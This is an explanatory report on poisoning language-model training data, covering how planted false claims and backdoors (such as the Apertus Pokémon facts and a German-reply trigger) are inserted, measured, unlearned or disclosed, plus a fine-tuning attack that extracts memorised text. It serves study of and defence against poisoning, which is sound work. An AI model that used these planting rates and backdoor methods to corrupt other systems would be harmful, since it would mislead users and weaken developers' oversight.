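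Correcting a known error directly should be easier than removing it through unrelated training. Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims by fine-tuning models on synthetic documents, and a developer could use the same method with true documents. The method worked best for claims to which a model already assigned a high probability, so the truth should often be easier to restore than the falsehood was to plant. Han and colleagues inserted false medical claims by editing a model's weights directly, and a reverse edit might remove them. Neither group tried to repair a model that had learned a false claim from scattered web text.

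Every such repair requires the developer to know what is wrong. *Apertus* notes that unlearning, or training a model to forget particular examples, requires developers to identify those examples first and deal with them case by case, and that it can damage the model's other abilities. Blocking certain answers is simpler but leaves the information in the weights. *Apertus* also cites an attack in which a little further training made GPT-4 and a Llama 2 chatbot reproduce thousands of passages from their training data, so a model can retain text that its normal answers don't reveal.

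Adding clean text isn't a reliable fix either. Unrelated training did not remove the false capitals that Tian and Rizoiu taught their models. In *Homeopathic Learning*, adding clean data strengthened a preference for owls, but only when the poisoned examples contained a trigger name, so clean data may not strengthen planted claims that have no trigger.

Full retraining, like the cheaper repairs, requires someone to find the planted text first. A developer who retrains on the same corpus without removing that text will teach the new model the same false claim. Retraining makes most sense when the developer can identify a large body of bad text but not the individual claims that the model learned from it.

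### Planting harmless test documents

Developers can measure their exposure by planting something harmless in the training data and checking whether the model learns it. Zhang and colleagues suggested doing this with harmless backdoors at several poison rates.

The Apertus developers also planted several false facts about Pokémon in their training data. For each one, they added 50 documents, written as fan posts, chats and paragraphs that restated the claim many times. Elsewhere, the corpus contained correct information about the same Pokémon. The developers also added 50 conversations, each appearing twice, to plant a backdoor meant to make the model reply in German. They used the planted material only in pretraining, so tests of the finished models can show whether the false facts or the backdoor survive post-training.

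The experiment is much closer to real planting than most earlier ones. Apertus has versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and both were trained on more than 13 trillion tokens. If the Pokémon documents averaged 500 tokens, each false fact made up about 2 tokens per billion, while the lowest rate in Graf and colleagues' brand experiments was 10,000 per billion. The corpus also contains documents about 100 fictional events, repeated 10, 100 or 1,000 times. Since no other text contradicts those events, comparing them with the Pokémon facts could help show how well true text protects a model.

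In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments at once while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. They altered 1.8 percent of the training data, partly to plant backdoors, and found little effect on overall performance. In one experiment, a program checked every 1,000 steps how well the model knew some invented facts, then adjusted how often those facts appeared in the training data. By the end, the model answered 25 percent of the questions about them correctly. Researchers could use the same program to estimate how much planted text a model needs to learn a false claim about a real subject.

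Documents that developers insert directly into a corpus don't test the crawler or the filters. To test those too, developers would have to put the documents on web pages and process those pages like any others.

### What developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data on a standard form. The form covers data sources, website owners who opted out and the removal of illegal content, but not planted or false text. In its summary, the Swiss National AI Institute reports that it removed toxic documents and applied quality filters. A well-written page with a false length for the Danube is neither illegal nor toxic, and could pass both checks. The institute also lists NVIDIA's Nemotron among its sources but doesn't say whether anyone searched it for campaign text.

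Companies acknowledge the problem. Anthropic, for example, warns that planted web text can teach a model dangerous behaviour. Outsiders could judge how well a company deals with this only if it published which campaigns it searched for, how much text it removed and what happened to any test documents.

### Costs and the power to exclude

Broad exclusions can remove far more good text than bad. A developer who used Brandizzi's list of supposed Pravda domains as a blocklist would have lost about 36 other documents, many of them probably from ordinary newspapers, for each piece of hardcore propaganda removed. The loss is especially large in languages with little text. In Uyghur, excluding state media could remove almost a fifth of the web text available for teaching a model the language.

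Removing comments would also delete corrections, such as replies pointing out that the Volga is longer. Zhang and colleagues note that large-scale filtering can erase the experiences of marginalised people, who may be more likely to describe them on forums than in newspapers.

Someone also has to decide which sources are unreliable. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) argues that reliability ratings contain disputable judgements and so should not decide whether a claim is true. Many campaigns concern wars, elections or the conduct of governments, where claims are harder to check than the length of a river. A government that can tell developers which sources to exclude could also make them exclude its critics' writing.
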